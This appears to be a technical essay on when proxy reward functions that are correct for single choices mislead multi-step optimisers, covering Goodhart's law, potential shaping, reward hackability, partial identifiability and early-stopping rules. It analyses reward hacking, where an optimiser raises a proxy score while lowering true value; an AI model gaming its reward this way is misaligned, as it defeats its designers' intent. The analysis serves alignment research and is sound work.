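# When an objective that is good enough for one step is good enough for many: lookahead, chance and changing states

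## One-step choices, proxies and what "sufficient" means

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone maximises in place of the thing they care about. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Proxies are often unavoidable because the real goal is too complex to write down or too expensive to measure. They are routine in machine learning, where a designer writes or learns a numerical score and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly.

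The simplest way to judge a proxy is to check whether the option it ranks highest in a single choice is the one the designer would have wanted. But many optimisers add up scores over a long series of steps, and their early choices determine which choices they face later. A proxy that never errs in any single choice can then still lead to a bad plan. The questions of how this happens and what rules it out arise in different forms in decision theory, control, operations research and reinforcement learning.

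The *true objective* is what the designer wants to maximise. The *proxy* is the measurable objective that the optimiser maximises instead. A *one-step problem* is a single choice judged on its own, ignoring later choices and later states.

### States, actions and totals

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it roughly as follows. A *state* $s$ is the situation in which an agent chooses, and an *action* $a$ is one of the options there. The *transition* $\tau(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over the next state $s'$. Each move brings a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward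 once for every step that it lies in the future, so that the *return*, the total along a whole path, is

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Three averages of this total come up often. The *value* of a state is the expected return from there under a policy, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s]$. The *action value* is the expected return after taking a particular action first and then following the policy, $Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')]$. The *advantage*, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much one gains or loses in expected return by taking $a$ now instead of following the policy. A star marks the same quantities under the best policy. Since $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ among the available actions, the advantage $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for every other.

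Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, asks that a state hold all the information necessary and sufficient to compute the rewards, the constraints and the transition. For a battery that trades with the power grid, the state must include at least the current price and the battery's charge. Without the charge, one can't tell how much energy there is to sell.

### Sufficient and order-sufficient

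Now fix a decision problem. That means fixing a set $\Pi$ of available choices (single actions in a one-step problem, whole policies in a longer one) and an environment, so that every choice $\pi$ has a true total $J(\pi)$ and a proxy total $\hat{J}(\pi)$. The proxy is *sufficient* in this problem if every choice that maximises $\hat{J}$ also maximises $J$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \hat{J}(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

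It is *order-sufficient* if the two rank all choices alike, so that for every pair, $\hat{J}(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi')$ exactly when $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi')$. The second property implies the first and is much stronger. One reason to want it is that real algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and a proxy that is right only about the best policy gives no guarantee about the one they stop at. Skalse and colleagues make this point when they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies.

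Whether a proxy is sufficient or order-sufficient depends on the available choices. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3. The proxy is one point per room. For any single room, the proxy correctly ranks cleaning it above leaving it dirty. Across all eight cleaning plans, the proxy is still sufficient, because cleaning every room scores highest on both the proxy and the true objective. It isn't order-sufficient, because the attic and bedroom together score 2 on the proxy and the kitchen alone scores 1, while their true values are 2.5 and 3. If the robot's battery lasts either for the two smaller rooms or for the kitchen, the proxy ranks the wrong plan first, even though only the available choices have changed.

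The environment matters just as much. In the invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues consider a reward function that someone learns under one set of transitions, say in a simulator, and uses under another. Two reward functions can agree exactly, on average over next states, in the first environment. Wherever the second environment's transitions differ, the learned function's average reward can be any number whatever. (The result needs rewards that depend on the next state; it is not a fact about every kind of reward function.)

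Reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it in the paper with the cleaning robot, is similar to these definitions but not identical. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy total while lowering the true total. A constant proxy never ranks one policy above another, so it is always unhackable. It is also useless, and in general not sufficient, because every choice ties for best. Over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank policies identically and those in which one member gives every policy the same total. This standard is hard for a proxy to meet, which is part of the reason to consider the weaker property of sufficiency.

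### How a proxy fails in a single choice

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* variant, strong selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between them, as when a teacher changes grades without students learning any more. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different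 goals exploits the proxy. A common example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

Most of these failures can happen in one step. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection from a fixed set of options. Causal failures need an intervention, but one is enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case with single answers from a language model. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may reward length, and selecting on the score then yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial failures need someone else to act as well, even if the person who sets the measure chooses only once, so a lone chooser with fixed options can't run into them.

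The damage from regressional noise depends on how the error is distributed. If the error is normally distributed, options with a very high proxy score are worse than they look, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's model they are still better on average than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same additive model with other kinds of error. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top proxy scores. Selecting for even higher proxy scores then makes results worse, and this problem can't be detected from ordinary scores.

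This can happen without noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model with no uncertainty, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses more resources, and the total is limited. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the search converges to a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose a missing feature were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy score. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy counts would raise the score, so the original state couldn't have had the highest possible score.

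Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with true utility $x + y$ and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible point is about (3.32, 3.32), with utility 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. It is a loss of 1.75 from (3, 3) but a gain of 0.25 from (2, 2), although a much better point was available.

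Two conditions separate these cases:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Given the theorem, the proxy's favourite state is then never truly best, and the proxy is not sufficient.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing feature is above its minimum in the status quo, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

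In the example Minimal Balance holds wherever one starts. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) and fails from (2, 2).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that this is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if the features' lower bounds are low enough. In the example, it holds even when the search starts from (2, 2), where maximising the proxy helps. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function that is bounded below, although such a bound does nothing to keep a proxy aligned with utility. Both objections seem right. Neth's own conditions concern where the search ends up, so the proxy could still help for a long time before then, and the conditions don't specify when it would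 start to do harm.

### Left or right

The harm in Neth's model arises because the optimiser gives up beauty to gain happiness. If the feature missing from the proxy will be the same whatever one picks now, the present choice offers no such trade-off. Leaving that feature out is then harmless, but a second step can bring the trade-off back.

An agent in a start state can go left, which is rated 1, or right, which is rated 0. In either of the next states it acts once more, and the best action there is rated 1 and the alternative 0. Being in the left state carries a penalty of 3, whatever the agent does there. The rating omits this penalty because it compares actions within a state.

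At the start, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 for that step alone. In the right state, the true rewards are also 1 and 0. The rating matches these values in both states. In the left state, the true rewards are −2 and −3, and the rating is off by 3 for both actions but still ranks them correctly. The rating is therefore order-sufficient in each of the three one-step problems. The next calculation adds up the rewards over two steps without discounting.

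| Plan | Sum of ratings | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then the best action | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 |
| Right, then the best action | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Left has the higher rating, 2 to 1, but its true value is lower by 2, as the advantage shows: $A^*(\text{start}, \text{left}) = -1 - 1 = -2$. The error arises because the cost of 3 was the same for every option in each choice the rating had to get right, but differed between options once the agent could choose between states. None of Goodhart's one-step problems contributes to the error, since there is no noise or extreme region and the rating is as accurate as a comparison within a state can be.

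Whether the rating picks the better action depends on the cost $c$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The true value of left is $1 + \gamma(1 - c)$ and that of right is $\gamma$, so left is better as long as $\gamma c < 1$. Without discounting, the rating is therefore right for any cost below 1. With a cost of 3, it is right only if $\gamma$ is below a third. At $\gamma = 0$, the case that myopic training aims at, it is right whatever the cost. The form of the omitted term also matters. Potential shaping, for instance, adds terms on entering a state that are cancelled on leaving it, but nothing cancels the cost of 3.

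This kind of omission also occurs in practice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a method for training language models on human comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the standard statistical model of such data, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference of their rewards, $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$, so any function $f(x)$ of the prompt added to both rewards cancels. Two reward functions that differ by such an $f$ produce the same comparisons and the same optimal policy, so $f$ is not needed when the model gives a single answer to a given prompt. But in a longer conversation, where one answer influences the next prompt, $f$ has the same role as the missing cost.

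### Three ways to extend the one-step problem

The two-step plan differs from the single choice in several ways, and a proxy must meet a separate requirement for each.

The simplest extension is to have *several steps* and add up their scores. The comparison is then between sums of ratings, so errors that are harmless in each single comparison may add up. The cleaning robot, for example, makes three correct judgements about single rooms but ranks combinations of rooms wrongly. But addition alone does fairly little harm. Suppose that in the left/right case a coin toss, rather than the agent, decides which state comes next. Both first moves then carry the same expected loss of 1.5, and left is truly better, 0.5 to −0.5, which agrees with the rating. The survey section *Immediate Reward* gives the general rule that if actions don't influence state transitions, the problem reduces to maximising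 immediate reward in the current state.

Even within one step, a *stochastic criterion* requires more than a correct order, because chance makes the distances between scores matter. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. The choice is between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. The toss is better, with a true average of 1.5 against 1, but the proxy ranks the certain outcome higher, at 2 against 1.5. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons, which carry only ordinal information, as an inadequate source for learning rewards in stochastic environments. A designer may also care about risk as well as the average, and then the proxy has to get the spread of outcomes right too.

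In *transition-coupled* choice the optimiser counts what an action does to the state in which it will choose next. This is what broke the rating in the left/right example. Write $C(s,a)$ for the immediate reward of an action and $s'$ for the next state. Without discounting, the equation that Powell gives for the best total still to come is then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left( C(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \right).$$

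The one-step problem has only the first term, $C$. Coupling adds the second, and a proxy that ranks decisions correctly by $C$ may carry no information about it. For the battery on the grid, $C$ is the profit from this hour's trade, and the second term is the value of the remaining charge. An operator who followed a score that ranks every hour's trades correctly by that hour's profit would sell all the charge in the first hour, at any price above zero.

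## Which errors in an objective cancel in one step but not over several

A rating can differ from the true reward in many ways without affecting a one-step choice. Some of these differences start to matter when outcomes are uncertain, and others when the optimiser adds up rewards over several steps. In each case, we can say exactly which differences leave the ranking of choices unchanged.

### One choice, with and without chance

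In a one-step choice where each action has a certain outcome, only the order of the rewards matters. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps that order, such as squaring when no reward is negative. The transformation can differ from state to state, because no single choice compares rewards from two states.

Chance removes most of this freedom. A certain reward of 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3.5, which averages 1.75. Squaring the rewards reverses this ranking, because the certain reward becomes 4 and the gamble then averages 6.125.

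For lotteries, the only harmless change is to multiply all rewards by a positive number and add a constant. This is a classical result, for which Skalse and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). To see why so little freedom remains, take a best outcome $B$, a worst outcome $W$ and a third outcome $M$ in between. For some probability $p$, getting $M$ for certain is exactly as good as getting $B$ with probability $p$ and $W$ otherwise. An objective $u$ that ranks all lotteries correctly must then satisfy

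$$u(M) = p\,u(B) + (1-p)\,u(W).$$

Once someone has picked numbers for $B$ and $W$, the number for every other outcome follows. Those two free numbers amount to a scale and a constant. Both can still vary by state while each choice stands alone, so a rating could score one state's outcomes out of 10 and another's out of 100. (If only a few lotteries are on offer, other transformations may also happen to be harmless.)

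### Several steps

When rewards are added over several steps, squaring each reward can change which sequence is best, even if nothing is random. Rewards of 2 and then 2 total 4, while rewards of 3 and then 0.5 total 3.5, so the first sequence is better. With squared rewards, the totals are 8 and 9.25, so the second sequence ranks higher.

It also rules out scales and constants that vary by state. The left/right example showed this for constants. For scales, suppose an agent can move, at no reward, either to state A, where its best action is worth 1, or to state B, where its best action is worth 2. A rating that triples every reward in A and leaves those in B unchanged still ranks all lotteries within A correctly, but it wrongly ranks moving to A above moving to B, because it values A at 3 and B at 2.

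To find which errors still cancel over several steps, we can treat a whole path as a single outcome. A policy is then a lottery over paths, and the rule for lotteries lets us multiply the return $G$ by one positive number and add one constant. In the invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues translate this into changes to the rewards of single steps. We can multiply all rewards by the same positive number and apply potential shaping, provided the potential has the same value in every possible starting state. Rewards on transitions that can never occur don't matter.

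Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over three steps, with discounting, the added terms are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)].$$

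The potential of $s_1$ appears once with a factor of $\gamma$ and once with $-\gamma$, so it cancels, and the potential of $s_2$ cancels in the same way. Only the terms for the first and last states remain, $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. After $n$ steps the remainder is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and a finite set of potentials is bounded, so the new return is $G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't influence where it starts, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In every state $s$, the value and the action values all fall by $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the advantage unchanged.

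If a path could end in a state with a non-zero potential, the leftover term would reward the agent for stopping in some states rather than others, so the definition sets the potential of terminal states to zero. For example, a bonus of 1 on every step is harmless on endless paths, because it is potential shaping with $\Phi = -1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. In a task that can end, that potential would break the rule for terminal states, and the bonus gives the agent a reason to take longer.

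In the left/right example, suppose the agent lost 3 on entering the left state and gained 3 on leaving it. This would be potential shaping with $\Phi = -3$ in that state, and it would not change either plan's total.

### The converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the term added to the reward isn't potential shaping, it makes a wrong policy optimal for some transitions and some true rewards.

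A small environment shows why. Call the added term $F(s,s')$. (If it also depended on the action, two actions that lead to the same next state would get different bonuses, and this alone could change the choice between them.) Let $e$ be a terminal state, where the added term is zero from then on, and define $\Phi(s) = -F(s,e)$. Now suppose an agent in $s$ has two routes to $e$:

- Going straight there earns a bonus of $F(s,e) = -\Phi(s)$.
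- Going through $s'$ earns a bonus of $F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',e) = F(s,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$.

The two bonuses are equal exactly when $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the formula for potential shaping. If $F$ doesn't have this form, the equation fails for some pair of states, and one route gets a bonus that is larger by some amount $\delta$. Let the true rewards favour the other route by $\delta/2$. Once the bonus is added, the agent takes the wrong route. (If $s'$ is $s$ itself, the same argument works by comparing leaving at once with staying forever.)

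The converse only promises that a bad environment exists. A designer who knows the transitions in advance can safely make more changes than this.

### Known and unknown transitions

The exact result for a known environment is in a later paper. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if one can turn the first into the second by positive scaling, potential shaping and *S'-redistribution*. The last of these is any change that keeps the average reward of each action in each state. If $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$, this means that

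$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0.$$

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. A reward of 2 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 4 in one case and 0 in the other. Replacing one reward with the other therefore doesn't change any policy's expected total.

The rule for lotteries over paths left out S'-redistribution because it covers every conceivable lottery. With fixed transitions, the agent can choose only among the lotteries that some policy produces, so it can't keep the half of the gamble that pays 4 and decline the other half. If the transitions are unknown, and the objective must rank policies correctly whatever they are, S'-redistribution is no longer allowed. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions agree on all distributions over paths, from every starting state, if and only if they differ by potential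 shaping and positive scaling.

| Decision problem | Changes that keep the ranking |
|---|---|
| One choice among certain outcomes | Any strictly increasing transformation, which may differ by state |
| One choice among lotteries | Positive scale plus a constant, both of which may differ by state |
| Several steps, known transitions | One common positive scale, potential shaping, S'-redistribution |
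| Several steps, unknown transitions | One common positive scale, potential shaping |

The table is about the whole ranking. If only the best policies have to come out right, and the transitions are known, much more is harmless. Skalse and Abate's condition for this is that some function $\psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\psi(S')] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. In other words, one can pick any new value function $\psi$ and then choose rewards so that the best actions just reach it and all others fall short, by any amount.

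For example, setting $\psi = 0$ allows a reward of 0 for every best action and −1 for every other action. This reward has the right optimal policies, but it penalises two trivial mistakes more than a single disastrous one made at the same time as the first of them. Skalse and Abate show that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has pairs of reward functions that share all their optimal policies but rank other policies differently. A sufficient proxy can therefore be far from order-sufficient, and an algorithm that stops short of the optimum can choose a worse policy as a result. The reward of 0 and −1 also saves little work, since writing it down requires knowing the best action in every state.

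### Allowing ties

A natural way to relax the requirement of an identical ranking is to allow ties. A crude proxy often gives two plans the same score, which seems less serious than ranking them the wrong way round. Unhackability allows such ties, but over all stochastic policies the only extra cases it admits involve constant rewards.

The reason that Skalse and colleagues give is that total reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Let the visit count $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounted like the rewards. Then

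$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a).$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as an arrow. A policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction.

Suppose two arrows of length 1, $u$ for the true reward and $v$ for the proxy, point in different directions. (This leaves out any part of the arrows that no change of policy can affect.) If a policy's point moves slightly in the direction $v - u$, the proxy total changes in proportion to $v \cdot (v-u) = 1 - u \cdot v$, which is positive, while the true total changes in proportion to $u \cdot (v-u) = u \cdot v - 1$, which is negative. This works however small the angle between the arrows is, provided that policies exist in every direction around the starting point. They do if the starting policy gives every action some probability, because one can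 then shift the probabilities slightly in any way.

The theorem also applies under some milder restrictions, such as considering only policies whose total is within some margin of the best, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. The same argument works because both sets still contain small regions in which one can move in every direction.

Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable on that set without ranking the policies identically. One can find such a proxy by gradually rotating the arrow of the true reward towards an arrow that reverses some pair of policies, and stopping at the first tie. This works because two policies must tie before they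 swap places.

In a finite environment, the deterministic policies form such a set, as with the cleaning robot's eight plans. If all three rooms are worth the same, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes.

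How much room this gives depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues examined one with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Of the 24 strict orderings of these policies, 12 arise from some reward function. In each of these 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making all four equal.

Restricting an agent to a finite set of policies is a severe limitation in practice, since many training methods adjust probabilities continuously. But the definition of hackability is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal whether the loss of true reward is tiny or huge, and it includes policies that training would be very unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, but the existence of a policy that does would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. Hackability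 therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not when an optimiser will produce one.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same picture to follow a policy during optimisation. The points that represent policies fill a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, whose corners represent deterministic policies. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in the direction of its arrow without leaving the polytope.

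Only the part of a reward's arrow that lies within the polytope's dimensions affects how the reward ranks policies. Potential shaping changes only the rest of the arrow, and positive scaling changes only the arrow's length. So if we remove the part that doesn't affect the ranking from two arrows, the angle between them is zero exactly when their rewards rank all policies alike.

A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose the proxy's vector is $(1,2)$ and the true reward's vector is $(-1,3)$, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The policy starts at $(0,0)$, and the polytope limits the first coordinate to at most 3 and the second to at most 2.

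| Point reached | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$, the start | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,2)$, at the ceiling | 5 | 5 |
| $(3,2)$, in the corner | 7 | 3 |

At first the policy moves straight along the proxy's arrow, and both totals rise. At the ceiling it can no longer go up, so the best way to increase the proxy is to move right, which lowers the true total. The true total can fall like this only if the angle between the two arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular to the boundary. Here the first angle is 45 degrees and the second is about 27. Each new boundary changes the direction again, and the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues argue that this is why more optimisation increases the risk of a fall.

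They tested how often this happens in grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, trees and random environments. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure, starting with nearly random behaviour. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward first rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate for real proxies, which people design with the true objective in mind.

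In further experiments, the drop tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and true reward was larger (a correlation of about 0.29). The number of states had no significant effect. Agents with a lower discount factor had slightly smaller drops, but the correlation was only about 0.07, so discounting explains about half a percent of the variation. This is weak evidence that short-sighted agents are safer. The geometry doesn't require several steps, since a single state with three actions already gives a triangle with edges to run into. But over several steps, two rewards can agree on every individual choice and still have a large angle between them.

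The angle also limits how much harm a proxy can do, because it belongs to a family of distances between reward functions for which Skalse and Abate proved a bound on the loss. If an optimiser replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high on the proxy, the loss of true reward is at most a constant times the product of the distance and the range of the true reward. They also proved that the worst-case loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Comparing the reward numbers directly would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its numbers a lot without changing its ranking. A tiny reward and its negative also have nearly the same numbers, even though their rankings are opposite.

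### When to stop

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Write $\hat{J}$ for the proxy total and $\hat{r}$ for the relevant part of the proxy's arrow. Karwowski and colleagues stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as the next step would give

$$\frac{\hat{J}(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat{J}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F_{\pi_{i+1}} - F_{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert \hat{r} \rVert.$$

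The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. No true reward within the angle $\theta$ decreases while this rate stays above the threshold, but at least one would once it falls below. If the rate never increases along the path, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst case over all candidate true rewards of a given size.

In the example with the ceiling, the threshold for 45 degrees is about 1.58. The gain falls from about 2.24 per unit on the way up to 1 along the ceiling, so the rule stops at $(1,2)$, where the true total peaks at 5. But if the true arrow had been $(1,3)$, only about 8 degrees from the proxy, the true total would have risen from 7 to 9 along the ceiling, and stopping would have forfeited that increase.

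In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between about 10% of the reward in random environments and about 44% in the cliff-walking tasks. It seems most useful where a drop would be much worse than a mediocre result. It also depends on a correct bound for the angle. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive check of the true reward, such as expert judgement. They also describe a version that uses a better estimate of the reward whenever the rule would stop, and prove that it reaches the true optimum if the error in the estimates shrinks to zero.

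### New transitions and new discount factors

The angle and the visit counts are both specific to one environment and one discount factor. This matters when someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. Even with unlimited data, it can't distinguish between rewards that would produce the same behaviour.

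Skalse and Abate study three standard models of the demonstrator. One always acts optimally, and the other two act partly at random. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes better actions with higher probability, while a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator balances earning reward against keeping its behaviour random. Under all three models, the data leave both S'-redistribution and potential shaping undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the reward was learned. Under the two partly random models, the learned reward even ranks all policies correctly there, if the model of the demonstrator is right.

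The guarantee no longer holds if the transitions change. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance during training, and the learned reward wrongly adds 1,000 for reaching X and subtracts 1,000 for reaching Y. These errors cancel on average, so no behaviour in training reveals them. If the chances in the new environment are 51% for X and 49% for Y, the action's expected reward is 20 too high. However small the difference between the environments, large enough errors in the reward would have the same effect.

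The invariance paper showed that average rewards can take any value where the transitions differ. Skalse and Abate add that the optimal policies can also be wrong, even if the transitions differ in only one state and by an arbitrarily small amount. For any true reward, some rewards that fit the training data equally well are as far apart in the new environment as the distance measure Skalse and Abate use allows.

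A change in the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. A shaping term that cancels under discount factor $\gamma_1$ can be rewritten for another factor $\gamma_2$ as

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets cancels under the new factor, but the last part is a real reward or penalty for entering $s'$. If the factor changes from 0.90 to 0.91 and the state has a potential of 1,000, the agent receives an undeserved penalty of 10 each time it enters. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee holds after any change of discount factor, unless actions don't affect the next state, in which case the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

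These are worst cases, and a learning algorithm may not tend to add huge terms that cancel. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, it only matters whether two *simple* rewards can fit the same data and then give different results.

They also consider ruling out S'-redistribution by allowing only rewards that depend on the state and action. This does not remove the problem, because potential shaping remains as $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$, averaged over the training transitions. Under new transitions it leaves a remainder of $\gamma$ times the difference between the old and new averages, which can again be arbitrarily large. Learning from several environments, which Skalse and colleagues suggest in the invariance paper, looks more promising to me than restricting the form of the reward. Terms that cancel under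 one set of transitions may affect behaviour under another, where the data can expose them.

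## Scores that already count the future

A score can mislead an agent that plans several steps ahead even if it already includes future reward. The clearest example is the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which includes all the reward expected after the action. An agent that picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ at each step is optimal by definition. But if the agent treats $Q^*$ as a reward and adds it up over several steps, it can choose a worse plan.

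### The detour

Suppose an agent can finish now and receive a reward of 10, or take a detour that gives 0 on the first step and 9 on the second, with no discounting.

| Plan | True total | Sum of $Q^*$ | Sum of $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour, then collect | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 + 9 = 18 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Starting the detour has a $Q^*$ of 9 because this value includes the payment on the next step. Collecting the payment also has a $Q^*$ of 9. Adding the two values counts the same payment twice, so the detour seems to be worth 18.

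If the agent acts optimally after its first step, a reward that arrives on step $n$ is counted $n$ times in the sum. A corridor of eleven steps with a reward of 1 at the end would therefore score 11 and beat the immediate 10. If the agent could also wait at the start for free, it would never finish. Waiting has a $Q^*$ of 10, because the agent can still finish afterwards, and the sum would count this 10 again on every step it waits. With discounting, the two sums in the table become 10 and $18\gamma$, so the detour still wins whenever $\gamma$ is above 5/9.

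The advantage $A^*$ avoids this by subtracting the value of the agent's current state, which is 10 at the start and 9 on the detour. Finishing scores 10 − 10 = 0, starting the detour scores 9 − 10 = −1, and collecting the payment scores 9 − 9 = 0. The detour's total score is 1 lower than the score for finishing, which matches how much worse the detour is.

### Why the optimal advantage can be added up

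$A^*$ is the true reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Shaping turns the reward into $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. Averaged over the next state, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. Taking the average, which is an S'-redistribution, doesn't change it either as long as the transitions stay the same. The rule for terminal states also holds, because no reward follows them, so their value is zero.

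Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give another proof that $A^*$ preserves the optimal policies. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and an agent gets it only by taking a best action every time. The discount factor plays no part in this argument, so an agent can add up $A^*$ with any discount factor and still make the same best choices. (They are the best choices for the discount factor that went into $A^*$. The ranking of the other policies can change.)

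All of this requires exact values. Suppose an estimate of $A^*$ is 2 too high for every action in the detour state. The best action in that state still scores highest, as in the left/right example, but an agent that adds up the scores gets −1 + 2 = 1 for the detour and 0 for finishing, so it takes the detour.

Errors in the value function alone are less dangerous, because if a designer shapes the true reward with a wrong estimate of $V^*$, the added terms still cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to shape rewards with a potential that need not be correct. But if someone learns the advantage directly, without knowing the reward, the errors may not cancel.

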